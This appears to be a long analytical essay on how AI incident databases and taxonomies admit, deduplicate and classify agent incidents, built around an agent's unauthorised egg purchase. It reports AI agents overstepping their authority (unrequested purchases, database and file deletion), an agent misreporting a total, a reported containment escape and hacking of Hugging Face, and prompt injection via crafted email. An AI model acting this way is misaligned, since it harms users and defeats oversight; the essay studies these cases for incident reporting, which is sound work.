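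A reviewer cannot classify this case without knowing which of three versions of the user's instruction is correct. In the first, the user asked the agent to "find learning resources". In the second, the agent misread an instruction to "enroll in good tutorials". In the third, the user asked it to find courses and "enroll in top-rated ones". Under the first version, the case would closely resemble the egg purchase, in which an agent told to search went on to buy. In the other two, the user asked for enrolment, and the dispute would be about whether that included paid courses.

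Quarantining the story is better than admitting it to AIR, because the quotation in Sujith's post has no traceable speaker and so does not establish that the purchase took place. The AIID's rule against reposts of unknown origin also supports quarantine. A lenient curator might still admit the story as a medium-confidence record, since the post is available and contains a quotation.

The story could leave quarantine if someone found the original thread and the user supplied a card statement or course receipts with the personal details removed. The agent's activity log would show exactly how the instruction was worded. Until then, the size of the amount is a reason for more caution. It is about 250 times Fowler's bill, so one anonymous comment would account for more than 99 per cent of the two losses combined.

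### What makes one record

The AI Incident Database (AIID) groups reports about the same event under one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counts more than 3,000 reports for just over 750 incidents, an average of about four each. If Fowler had sued OpenAI, or a regulator had opened an inquiry into the purchase, the AIID's editors would have added the new documents to Incident 1028 instead of creating a new incident.

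Deciding whether a report describes a new incident depends on someone noticing when another report describes the same event. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to search for names, places, systems and distinctive phrases before they create a record. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that links a new report to existing incidents with a similar meaning. For AIR, Kumar and colleagues looked for possible duplicates by comparing identifiers, quotations, sources, titles, vendors and dates, and the curator then reviewed every proposed match.

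The AIID has a different rule for repeated failures of the same product. It calls a separate event a "variant" if it involves the same system as a known incident, with similar causes and harm. Editors group variants under the first incident, and a variant does not need earlier coverage outside the database. Another Operator user who lost money because of a missing confirmation could therefore have submitted the case even if no journalist had reported it.

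The record of the egg purchase lists no variants, although OpenAI's statement suggested there were other cases. If ten people had reported similar purchases, the AIID might still have grouped them under one incident number, but its editors may create separate incidents where grouping would hide important differences. Anyone counting unauthorised purchases in the AIID should therefore check for variants as well as incident numbers.

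A similar purchase by ChatGPT's agent mode, which replaced Operator, would be harder to classify. The interface, model and safeguards may have changed, and Atherton and McGregor warn that even products with the same name can differ greatly over time. It would be safer to record the purchase as a new incident linked to the old one than as a variant, unless OpenAI confirmed that the same fault caused both.

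AIM's software makes these decisions automatically, and it has entered at least three records for the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach*, dated 25 July, describes one agent and one victim. *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer*, dated 28 July, adds a customer account at Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms*, also dated 28 July, describes two models and four further platforms, and adds a label for harm to human or fundamental rights.

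AIM's four-day window cannot fully explain the repetition, because the first and last of these entries are only three days apart and two share a date. According to the OECD, the software also compares each new entry's summary with those of the ten most similar existing entries, and uses a language model to decide whether any belong together. That check evidently did not group these three. The software writes each summary and its labels when it adds the entry, which would explain why the first still lists a single victim.

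For a large operation, Atherton and McGregor allow one record for the whole campaign and another for a part of it that has its own victim, date or consequence. On that basis, the Modal Labs customer might warrant a separate record. AIM's three entries do not divide the operation this way, because each includes the attack on Hugging Face.

The opposite error, combining several events in one entry, also occurs. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) combines reports from multiple developers whose files or databases the model had deleted, probably in separate events on different days. The number of AIM entries on a subject can therefore be higher or lower than the number of events.

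### Two AIM entries about agents spending money

The OECD's AIM classified its entry on card purchases by agents such as OpenClaw as an incident, although the entry does not identify a buyer, shop or amount. The entry also mentions deleted emails, and gives Taiwan as the location of such incidents and excessive permissions as their cause.

An editor at the AI Incident Database would probably refuse the same material. Atherton and McGregor exclude general claims that an editor cannot resolve into identifiable events. The database's published examples of refusals include an article about deepfakes and internet relationships, with the explanation "We lack a specific example." The Taiwanese purchases may well have happened, but anyone who wanted to use them would have to find the original article, and then a company or person willing to describe one of the purchases.

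The second entry, the OECD's *AI Agents Bypass Smartphone Security, Causing Financial Harm*, appears inconsistent. Its title and summary describe agents that took control of phone apps and users who lost money, but its classification is "hazard". The stated reason concerns digital romantic partners and their possible effect on social life.

The six articles attached to the entry, all from Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian news sites in December 2025, explain the mismatch:

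| Subject of the article | Articles | AIM's label for each article |
|---|---|---|
| A café in New York for dates with AI partners | 3 | Two hazards, one complementary information |
| A warning from the research firm Gartner about AI browsers | 1 | Hazard |
| AI agents that control phone apps | 1 | Incident |
| A change to AI features in Windows 11 | 1 | Complementary information |

The grouping software had put articles on four unrelated subjects together. AIM gives an event the most common label among its articles, so it labelled this one a hazard, because three articles were labelled hazards and only one an incident. The stated reason matches the one for an article about the café word for word, while the title and summary evidently came from the article about phones. The resulting entry does not describe any single event, even though each step followed a rule.

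Correcting the label would not produce a usable case either, because the article about phones is the only one on the subject, and AIM's explanation of it mentions users who lost money without identifying any of them. A researcher who filtered AIM for incidents would find the OpenClaw entry and miss this one, but neither provides a second confirmed purchase in addition to Fowler's. It is therefore worth opening the list of articles before citing an AIM entry, to check that the headline and the label are based on the same article.

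### Legal duties to report

A database editor can admit any case that meets the rules, but a legal reporting duty applies only to certain companies and certain harms. None of the duties below applied when Operator bought the eggs in February 2025, so it is more useful to consider whether they would apply if an agent made the same purchase now.

The European Union's AI Act has two duties to report serious incidents. Mengesha and colleagues explain that Article 73 covers high-risk systems, whose incidents are reported to national authorities, while Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, whose incidents are reported to the EU's AI Office. Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm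 to property or the environment.

A grocery-shopping agent is unlikely to be high-risk, because the EU AI Act limits that category to regulated products and listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. OpenAI might have a duty under Article 55 as the provider of the underlying model, but only if the loss were serious harm to property, and a loss of $31.43 plainly is not.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the new dates for the high-risk duties.

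California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires reports of "critical safety incidents". Mengesha and colleagues describe it as narrower than the EU's rules, because it applies to a handful of frontier developers and to catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. Under the statute, a loss of control has to cause death or bodily injury, so an agent that buys eggs against its user's wishes would not meet that test. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, has a similarly narrow scope.

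| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Does it cover a $31.43 purchase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | No |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | No |
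| OECD common reporting framework | Anyone, voluntarily | Incidents and hazards | Yes |

Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026. They also object that the EU's definition leaves out many harms most people would call serious.

The OECD's framework is the only entry in the table that would cover the purchase. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, collected 88 possible criteria from four sources, including the AIID, AIM and a portal for product recalls. They kept the 29 that appeared in at least three of the four sources or added something essential. Seven of these are mandatory in any report. The framework is meant to complement national law, and the OECD's *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* lists it as non-binding.

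Fowler could have supplied the date, a description and the harm. He could not have answered questions about the model or its training data, which made up 25 of the original 88 criteria. He would also have needed somewhere to send the form. Perset and colleagues planned to test the framework by opening AIM to public submissions, but the submission process is still under development, according to the OECD's page on AIM's methods.

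Small losses could in principle add up to a reportable event. Perset and Aranda's definition includes a "series of events" because, they note, an accumulation of smaller incidents may amount to a serious one. If a faulty update made an agent skip its confirmation step for 100,000 customers, and each lost $31.43, the total would be about $3.1 million. It is uncertain whether a regulator would treat that as one serious incident under the EU's AI Act, and someone would first have to connect the 100,000 complaints.

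Those complaints would first appear in private records, as refund requests at the shop, disputed payments at the card issuer or support tickets at the agent's developer. None of the AI reporting duties above requires these companies to combine or publish their records. If the card issuer's form records only whether the cardholder made the purchase, the issuer cannot count the cases that involved an agent.

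### Mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University proposes a hybrid system of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. A mandatory report would include the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. Voluntary and citizen reports could use the same template. CSET also recommends an independent investigative agency, because some facts may not be apparent at the time of the first report.

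The egg purchase shows why one reporting channel would not be enough. Fowler knew that he had not approved the order, which OpenAI could not have known from the charge alone. OpenAI could find out how often Operator skipped a confirmation and why. A citizen report could have established the event, and a voluntary report from OpenAI could have shown whether it was part of a pattern. A legal duty to report would matter if the pattern was large and OpenAI preferred not to disclose it.

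Each channel also distorts the record in its own way. Kumar and colleagues point to the VERIS Community Database, a public collection of data breaches, whose operators warn that legal requirements skew which breaches it contains. Records from a mandatory system for AI would likewise be skewed towards the events the law covered. The operators of NASA's voluntary system for aviation safety reports state that the reports cannot be used to estimate how often events occur. Citizen reports would bring in more cases like Fowler's but also more stories like the one about the $8,000 courses, so they would need the same checks on sources that AIR and the AIID apply.

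Anonymity involves a similar trade-off. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats it as one of seven choices in designing a reporting system. An employee who knows that a confirmation step is failing may report it only if the employer cannot identify them. But an anonymous customer is hard to question about the exact wording of an instruction, which may decide a disputed purchase.

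Cost is the main objection to including small losses. Staff would have to investigate each complaint, complete a report and correct it later, which for a $31 order could easily cost more than the loss. Perset and colleagues argue that countries should agree on a common format now because aligning their systems later would be expensive. That is a good reason to settle the format early, but it does not show that every unwanted grocery order deserves a full report.

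The other objection is confidentiality. A complete report on the egg purchase could include Fowler's address, details of his shopping accounts and records of how OpenAI's model works. Perset and colleagues leave privacy, intellectual property and security laws untouched, so a company could cite any of them to withhold information. Confidential reports to a regulator would reduce the problem, and companies might be more candid in them, but they would make it harder for others to learn from earlier cases. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's authorities have no mandate to share their reports publicly and that the American laws do not require disclosure either.

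For small losses, periodic totals would largely answer both objections. A developer could report each quarter how many checkouts its agents completed and how many of those lacked a required confirmation. The figures would not include any customer's address or shopping list, and they would provide the total number of checkouts, which the public databases lack. The count of unconfirmed checkouts would still miss any purchase that the developer's systems wrongly logged as approved, so customers would need a way to report those themselves.

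## Classifying a case

After a curator admits an event to a database, someone has to label it so that others can find it and compare it with similar cases. The egg purchase has only one published set of labels, which software assigned. To classify it under the other schemes, a reader has to apply their rules by hand.

### What the schemes record

MIT's labels come from two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy covers who or what caused a risk, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines an intentional risk as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and an unintentional risk as an unexpected one. The domain taxonomy sorts risks by subject into seven domains and 23 subdomains, including unfair discrimination and AI welfare.

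MIT's researchers built these taxonomies to sort risks they extracted from documents, and the categories fit actual events less well. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page labels the timing of 988 incidents, 958 of them as "post-deployment". Incidents nearly always happen after a product's release, so this field does little to narrow a search.

CSET's annotators first decided whether an event involved AI harm. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* lists four required elements: an entity that experienced the harm, a harm event or issue, a direct link to a system's behaviour, and an AI system behind that behaviour. Of the 20 incidents the annotators placed in wholesale and retail trade, 13 met this definition. They also recorded the sector, the system's autonomy, whether the event was a test, and whether the harm was tangible, such as a financial loss, or intangible, such as a violation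 of rights.

CSET's *Adding structure to AI harm* (2023) lets users add their own categories of harm but leaves the severity and spread of harm to future versions. Two annotators labelled each incident independently, which is stricter than AIR's procedure but laborious. According to CSET, the work began in June 2022, covered nearly 300 incidents and ended in June 2024, about eight months before Operator bought the eggs.

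The GMF (goals, methods and failures) taxonomy covers technical causes. An annotator labels what the system was for, which technology it used and what went wrong technically. Each label is marked "known" if it is almost certain or "potential" if it is probable, and the annotator attaches passages from the report to support it. According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, this caution is needed because news reports often lack technical details. The most common goals on that page include autonomous driving, face recognition and chatbots, none of which describes an agent that carries out tasks on websites.

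AIM's software labels the type of harm, the people affected, the industry, the business function and the system's task. The categories follow the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems. In AIM's entry about card purchases by agents such as OpenClaw, the industry is digital security and the business function is "ICT management and information security". Someone looking for unwanted purchases probably wouldn't choose either label.

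Kumar and colleagues designed AIR's fields around what the agent did:

- Causal role separates events in which the agent acted from those in which it was the target, a person acted on its output, or a source merely elicited a response from it.
- Disclosure class describes how the event came to light. "Safety failure" is the class for events with no attacker.
- The trigger belongs to one of eight families, including prompt injection, misuse and autonomous action without an adversary.
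- Autonomy has four levels, and the curator chooses the highest level of independent action that the event showed.
- The outcome is either realised harm or a demonstration.

AIR also has fields for the part of the system involved and for any safeguard the source describes. If the source does not mention a safeguard, the curator enters "unknown" rather than "none".

The last scheme comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks. OWASP (2025) released a Top 10 for agentic applications that December, with codes from ASI01 (agent goal hijack) to ASI10 (rogue agents). The list links several codes to past incidents. For example, it illustrates goal hijack with EchoLeak, in which a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data.

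Kumar and colleagues use the OWASP codes as an index of mechanisms and have written a rule for the evidence each code requires. A record can have several codes, with the dominant one listed first. The 451 records within OWASP's scope have 964 codes in total, about two each.

### SORT and the wording of a count

Unlike these taxonomies, which label individual cases, SORT defines a question about many cases. Mengesha and colleagues developed it because analysts who count "the same" type of incident often include different things, so their totals can't be compared. The letters stand for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. An analyst fills in each part of a standard question: among these subjects that have this opportunity for harm, how many risk events occur in this period? SORT is based on a similar formula in evidence-based medicine, which specifies the patient, intervention, comparison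 and outcome.

A question about unauthorised purchases might cover tasks that users give to computer-use agents (subject) in which the agent can reach a checkout with a saved card (opportunity). In how many of these tasks per calendar year (timeframe) does the agent complete a purchase that the user neither requested nor approved (risk event)? The egg purchase matches every part of this question for 2025. The case in which an OpenClaw agent removed someone from a gym's waiting list matches some parts at most, because no purchase took place.

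Small changes in the question's wording change the number of matches. If the risk event were "a purchase without a confirmation", the question would also cover a train ticket that the user requested but never approved at checkout. If the subject were "ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States", the egg purchase would still match, but similar purchases by other companies' agents would become partial matches. Mengesha and colleagues treat a high ratio of partial to full matches as a sign that the question may be too narrow.

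SORT cannot correct for poor records. In the chatbot study, a language model found 12 matches in the AIID for 2025, which yielded an estimate of 10,014 to 110,025 harmful conversations. Nearly all of that total came from two entries that described a general pattern instead of a single case. An estimate of purchases could go wrong in the same way if an analyst included AIM's OpenClaw entry and used software to guess how many purchases it represented.

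### The egg purchase under each scheme

The AI Incident Database publishes the four MIT labels at the top of this table. The remaining labels are unpublished and come from applying each scheme's written rules to Fowler's account. None of the organisations behind the schemes has endorsed them.

| Scheme | Field | Label for the egg purchase | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Entity | AI | Published, machine-assigned |
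| MIT | Intent | Unintentional | Published, machine-assigned |
| MIT | Timing | Post-deployment | Published, machine-assigned |
| MIT | Risk subdomain | 7.3, lack of capability or robustness | Published, machine-assigned |
| CSET | AI harm | Yes, a financial loss to Fowler | Applied by hand |
| CSET | Sector | Wholesale and retail trade | Applied by hand |
| CSET | Autonomy | Level 1, no simultaneous human oversight | Applied by hand |
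| GMF | Goal | Needs a label such as "web task automation" | Applied by hand |
| GMF | Technology | Transformer (known) | Applied by hand |
| GMF | Technical failure | Generalisation failure (potential) | Applied by hand |
| AIM | Harm type | Economic or property | Applied by hand |
| AIM | Stakeholder | Consumers | Applied by hand |
| AIM | Industry | Retail, or the nearest heading | Applied by hand |
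| AIM | Task | Goal-driven | Applied by hand |
| AIR | Causal role | Agent acted | Applied by hand |
| AIR | Disclosure class | Safety failure | Applied by hand |
| AIR | Trigger | Autonomous action without an adversary | Applied by hand |
| AIR | Autonomy | Semi-autonomous | Applied by hand |
| AIR | Outcome | Realised harm | Applied by hand |
| OWASP | Codes | ASI02, tool misuse, then ASI10, rogue agents | Applied by hand |
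| SORT | Match with the question above | Full match for 2025 | Applied by hand |

Most of these labels are easy to defend. The GMF technology is "known" because the AIID's record lists GPT-4, and the T in GPT stands for transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. OpenAI admitted that the confirmation was missing but gave no technical reason, so an annotator would have no passage to support a firmer label than "potential" for the technical failure.

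CSET's questions about tests do not affect these labels, because its annotators used "test" for trials before end users adopt a system, and Operator was already on sale.

### A failure of capability or a goal of its own

The published subdomain, 7.3, covers systems that fail to perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions. OpenAI's own test results support this choice because they show that the safeguard usually works but sometimes fails, which is a reliability problem.

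The main alternative is 7.1, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". Its definition is broader than the title suggests and covers any system that acts in conflict with its user's goals. Fowler wanted only to find cheap eggs, and Operator bought expensive ones. The definition also mentions goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns an aim that matches the intended one during training but departs from it elsewhere. For example, an agent trained mainly on shopping tasks that ended in an order might learn to place an order even when a user wanted only a price.

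No public evidence shows that this happened to Operator. The safer label is 7.3 given what is known, because it requires only that the agent failed. A reviewer who chose 7.1 would also have to say what the agent was pursuing, and would need its activity log to do so.

The safer label is also much less informative. The AI Incident Database's page lists 253 incidents under 7.3, about a quarter of all those with MIT labels. Domain 7 has 261 in total, so its other four subdomains have only eight combined. Conflicts between an agent's aims and its user's may be that rare in the database, or the software may use 7.3 for almost any malfunction that a news report does not explain.

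The label "unintentional" can mislead in a similar way. It is correct if it refers to people's expectations, since neither Fowler nor OpenAI expected the order. But Operator had to work through a checkout, and its reasoning text might show that it planned to place the order, so the label is not evidence that the agent clicked the wrong button.

The LessWrong post *Cause based AI risk classes beyond control centered thinking* proposes a category that would fit better. It covers failures to recognise and respect limits, including limits on scope and authority, even when the system's objectives are sound. Operator's objective of looking for eggs was sound, but it spent money without the authority to do so. The category would separate such cases from ordinary errors, such as misreading a price, without requiring a theory of the agent's goals. But the proposal is a forum post, and someone would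 have to test whether different annotators could apply the category consistently.

### Tool misuse, privilege abuse or rogue agent

Three OWASP codes could apply to a purchase made without approval. The rules in this table come from Kumar and colleagues, and the examples are invented.

| Code | Evidence required | A clear example |
|---|---|---|
| ASI02, tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely but within its granted privileges | An agent with permission to buy eggs orders 100 dozen |
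| ASI03, identity and privilege abuse | Someone or something abuses credentials, delegation or inherited privileges | An agent finds the password to a relative's account in an email and pays from that account |
| ASI10, rogue agents | The agent behaves harmfully or deceptively outside its intended function or authorised scope | An agent continues to buy after the user tells it to stop, and hides the receipts |

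How to classify the egg purchase depends on what Fowler granted. Operator used only the access he had given it, so ASI02 applies. But the order went beyond his request and cost him money, which meets the wording of ASI10.

The two codes are compatible if "privileges" means access and "scope" means the task. ASI02 should come first because it describes what happened without implying more than the evidence supports. "Rogue" may lead readers to expect deception or persistent disobedience. Operator did report the wrong total, but nothing suggests it tried to hide the real one.

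ASI03 is harder to rule out. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises it as covering agents that "unintentionally reuse" inherited access, and Operator placed an order using a login supplied for price comparison. But that reading would count nearly every unwanted purchase from a logged-in account as privilege abuse. It seems more useful to reserve the code for agents that obtain or extend access the user did not give them.

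TechRepublic's summary of ASI02 lists ambiguous prompts and excessive privileges as possible causes of tool misuse. Both may have contributed here. Fowler's remark about adding eggs to see the final price was somewhat ambiguous, and the saved card gave the agent more power than a search required.

AIR allows a curator to assign all three codes, but a search on any of them would then return a wider mix of cases. Kumar and colleagues warn against using the codes to rank risks, because the categories overlap and rules generated some of the assignments.

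### A confirmation step that did not fire

AIR's autonomy levels include "approval-gated copilot", for configurations in which a consequential action must pass an explicit confirmation step. This label could apply to Operator because the definition refers to configurations, and OpenAI had configured Operator to ask before placing an order.

AIR's rule is to judge a system by what it did in the event, which favours classifying Operator as "semi-autonomous". The model case for that level is very similar to the egg purchase. In that case, a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes in July 2025. It issued several consequential commands without approval for each one, but within a task that a user had delegated. Operator likewise placed an order without approval while working on a task from Fowler.

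The fully autonomous level would overstate Operator's independence, since it was working on a single errand for one person. Kumar and colleagues illustrate that level with a posting bot that chose and published text in a continuous loop without anyone's approval.

CSET's levels give a different result because they depend on what the human was doing. Fowler had walked away, so nobody was overseeing the agent and the purchase falls under level 1, which CSET calls fully autonomous. If he had stayed to watch and been able to intervene, the same purchase would have been level 2. If Operator had stopped at the checkout and left the decision to him, it would have been level 3. AIR's label would change only in the third situation.

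A researcher who combined the "fully autonomous" cases from the two datasets would therefore include the egg purchase from one but not the other. Neither label records that the product was supposed to ask the user first and did not, which is the most useful fact about this case. AIR has a separate field for safeguards and whether they failed, but the sources for 390 of its 487 records contain no information about what happened to any safeguard.

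### What a search by label misses

The coding table has no label for "purchase without consent". A case could carry the labels for a financial loss, an affected consumer and an agent acting without an attacker even if the agent bought nothing or the user had agreed to the purchase.

The Replit case shows that the labels can miss important differences between incidents. Under AIR's rules, it would probably have the same causal role, disclosure class, trigger, autonomy level and outcome as the egg purchase. The main difference would be the part of the system involved, which was a coding agent in the Replit case and a computer-use or browser agent in the egg purchase. Someone designing a test of checkout confirmations would learn much more from the egg purchase, but they would have to read the summaries to know this.

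Kumar and colleagues included fields in AIR for authority, for whether an action was reversible and for bands of financial loss, but too few sources contained this information for them to analyse the fields. The field for the tools an agent could access is "unknown" in all 487 records.

The AIID leaves such facts to its written descriptions. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to describe the authority an agent exercised, and give "initiating transactions" as one example. Their list of preferred terms includes "AI agent systems" but no term for purchases or payments.

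The same list already gives editors a standard phrase, "AI-assisted information manipulation", for describing influence campaigns. Adopting a similar phrase, such as "unauthorised transaction by an AI agent", would take little work and partly solve the problem. A text search could then find every case described that way, though it would not show how the cases differed.

### Six fields for transactions

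A few additional fields would make transaction cases comparable. The list below is based on the gaps described above, and no database or standards body has proposed it in this form.

| Field | What an editor would enter | Entry for the egg purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Task as given | The user's instruction, quoted where possible | Find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery |
| Spending authority | None, a named item, a limit, open-ended or unknown | None |
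| Confirmation status | Not required, approved, refused, required but not requested, or unknown | Required but not requested |
| Amount | The sum charged, and any different sum the agent reported | $31.43 charged, $19.68 reported |
| Reversibility | Whether the user could cancel or return the purchase after discovering it | Unknown |
| Refund | Full, partial, refused, not requested or unknown | Unknown |

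A record needs separate fields for the task and the spending authority because a user can describe an errand in detail without mentioning money. In the story about the $8,000 courses, the three versions of the instruction would produce different task entries and perhaps different authority entries. The authority field would also distinguish Operator from the Claude-based vending machine, whose job included buying stock.

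Confirmation status would identify a purchase that someone approved and later disowned. It would also distinguish a confirmation step that failed from a product that never had one. Neither field would identify hostile instructions on a web page, but AIR's trigger field already covers those. The first three entries and the trigger field would together distinguish the four situations that look alike on a card statement.

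Reversibility is whether the user could have undone the action, regardless of whether they received a refund. A shopper might be able to cancel a grocery order until someone packs it, while a cryptocurrency transfer usually cannot be undone. A quick alert could therefore have helped much more with one $30 loss than with another. The AIID could record refunds without a new field, since Atherton and McGregor already classify them as a form of redress among the responses to an incident.

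One objection to adding fields is that more of them would be left blank. AIR's experience supports this, as does an older example from the first edition of CSET's taxonomy, which had a field for whether an event had caused harm or been a near miss. The AI Incident Database lists 41 incidents as harm, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear or unknown. Since "unclear or unknown" was the most common answer to such a basic question, editors can expect many gaps under reversibility. Each field also takes time to complete, and CSET's annotators covered only a fraction of the database before they stopped.

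Blank fields can also mislead readers, who might take an empty refund field to mean that the customer got no money back, or compare average losses using only the cases with a published figure. Such an average would probably be too high, because reporters are more likely to cover large losses.

The objection is weaker for fields that editors complete only when an agent has spent money. AIR's coverage figures include hundreds of vulnerability reports and demonstrations that involved no purchase. A customer who complains about a charge usually knows the amount and can say what they asked for. Fowler's article supplies four of the six entries, but he is a technology journalist, and an ordinary complaint might supply fewer.

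Incomplete fields can also be useful for finding cases, even when they are unsuitable for statistics. Kumar and colleagues offer AIR's descriptions of safeguards for retrieving cases, but not for measuring how well safeguards work. A search for "required but not requested" would be worth running if it returned five well-documented cases, even if fifty others had no entry. An investigator could also use an "unknown" entry to identify what to ask the developer or the customer.

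The best compromise would require an entry for the task, the confirmation status and the amount, allow "unknown" as an answer, and make the other three fields optional. Editors could borrow GMF's practice of attaching a supporting passage to each label, so that a guess would not be mistaken for a fact. The databases contain so few transaction cases that editors could first try the fields on all of them and drop any field that was nearly always blank.

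## Reconstructing why the agent acted

An entry of "required but not requested" shows that Operator failed to ask before it paid, but neither it nor the other labels show why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that databases built on public reports lack the detail needed to find causes. For example, two accidents can involve the same self-driving vehicle and similar injuries, although one followed unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign. The paper proposes a method for tracing an agent's action back to its causes and lists the evidence that each step requires.

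### A method adapted from aviation

Aviation investigators use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which sorts the causes of an accident into four levels: organisational influences, unsafe supervision, preconditions for unsafe acts, and the unsafe acts themselves. Suppose a pilot lands badly in fog. The landing is the unsafe act and the fog is a precondition. A supervisor may have assigned him a route he had not trained for, and the airline may have cut its training budget. An investigator who stopped at the pilot's mistake would miss the causes that the supervisor or the airline could fix.

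Ezell and colleagues keep the idea of a chain of causes but divide it into three categories that suit AI agents.

System factors are the parts of an agent that stay the same from one task to the next. They include the training data and human feedback, the learning method, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the code that passes text and commands between the model, the user and the tools). A fault in any of these can cause a class of incidents. In May 2025, for example, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Even the developer may struggle to find such a cause. After an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI could suggest only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might together have caused the problem.

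Contextual factors are specific to each job and cover the task, the tools and the information. The user's request may be vague or conflict with another instruction. A tool may be unavailable, faulty or insecure, or it may give the agent more access than the job requires. Information may be false, blocked by a paywall, or written to manipulate the agent, as in a prompt injection.

Cognitive errors come last in the chain, closest to the harm. Ezell and colleagues divide them into four functions that an agent performs in order, and illustrate them with a coding assistant that has to add payments to a website:

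- Observation: the assistant overlooks a relevant part of the existing code.
- Understanding: it does not grasp that a subscription means billing the customer repeatedly.
- Decision-making: it builds its own form for card details when a safer one is available.
- Action execution: it leaves out the code that should handle errors.

Ezell and colleagues use the term "cognitive" for flaws that an observer can find in the agent's outputs or behaviour. The term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

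Most incidents have causes in more than one category. If a malicious web page gets an agent to send private data to a stranger, the page is a contextual factor and a weak filter in the scaffolding is a system factor. The developer can improve the filter, and whoever runs the agent can block the site. When a cause fits two categories, Ezell and colleagues advise analysts to choose the one that best helps them find a fix.

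The adaptation's three categories deal mainly with the agent and its surroundings, so they have no obvious place for some causes at the top of the aviation scheme. OpenAI released Operator knowing that it missed some confirmations, which an aviation investigator might class as an organisational influence. Fowler was away from the screen, which was a gap in supervision. Ezell and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete, so a reviewer can add both causes.

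### What evidence tests each cause

Reviewers need evidence to test a hypothesis about why an agent acted. Ezell and colleagues identify three sources: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools. For each, they separate what belongs in an incident report from what a developer or deployer should keep in case investigators ask for it.

| Evidence | Causes it helps to test | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
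|---|---|---|---|
| User's instructions and outside content, such as web pages | Contextual | Relevant parts, with personal details removed | Complete text, with times and session identifiers |
| System prompt and scaffolding logs | System | Relevant parts that are not sensitive | Inputs and outputs of every component |
| Reasoning text, responses and actions | All three | Relevant parts that are not sensitive | Complete record |
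| System documentation | System | Links to public documents and the exact version | Training details, test results and a log of changes |
| Settings and access to the model | All three, mainly by re-running the task | Settings that are not sensitive | Secure access to the same version |
| Tool information | Contextual | What the tool is, what it lets the agent do and whether it needs a login | Attempted actions, errors, source of the access, and the tool's state before, during and after |

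Cognitive errors are the hardest to test from outside. The only evidence about them in the log is the reasoning text, the record of responses and actions, and details such as timestamps. A card statement or a shop's order history doesn't include the reasoning, so Fowler could reconstruct what Operator bought but not how it came to buy it.

Ezell and colleagues give the contents of a shopping cart as an example of a tool's state. For the egg purchase, the cart could explain the $3 tip and $3 priority fee that puzzled Fowler, which the receipt can't do. It could show whether Instacart's checkout had selected both by default, in which case Operator may have overlooked them, or whether they appeared only after Operator clicked on something, which would mean it chose them.

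An agent's log may also omit events from an earlier session. When an agent works in a browser, the log consists largely of screenshots, and Ezell and colleagues note that these may not show whether someone had already agreed to a site's data policy. Screenshots may also not show that a card was saved months earlier. Users can fill some gaps by describing the accounts and permissions they gave the agent. OpenAI was also well placed to record what happened on the page, because Operator used a browser that OpenAI ran.

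A useful public report on a case as small as Fowler's could be short. It would need his exact instructions, the version of Operator, the charges, and the last few screenshots and reasoning steps before the order, with his address removed. The version number is important because it lets reviewers connect complaints about the same faulty release.

### Four explanations for the egg purchase

The cause of the purchase is not publicly known, since OpenAI did not give one in its admission. At least four explanations fit what OpenAI and Fowler have said.

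| Explanation | Type of cause | Public evidence for it | Log entry that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator misread the task as an order | Contextual (task) and cognitive (decision-making) | Fowler said it could add eggs to check the final price; OpenAI promised better detection of "ambiguous scenarios" | The reasoning after that remark and at the switch to Instacart, to see whether the goal changed from finding eggs to buying them |
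| Operator did not recognise the payment as a consequential step | Cognitive (understanding) | It missed some confirmations in OpenAI's tests | The screenshot and reasoning immediately before the click that placed the order |
| A confirmation check failed in the surrounding software | System (scaffolding) | OpenAI said Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations" | The scaffolding log, to see whether the model produced a question that never reached Fowler, or a check ran and failed |
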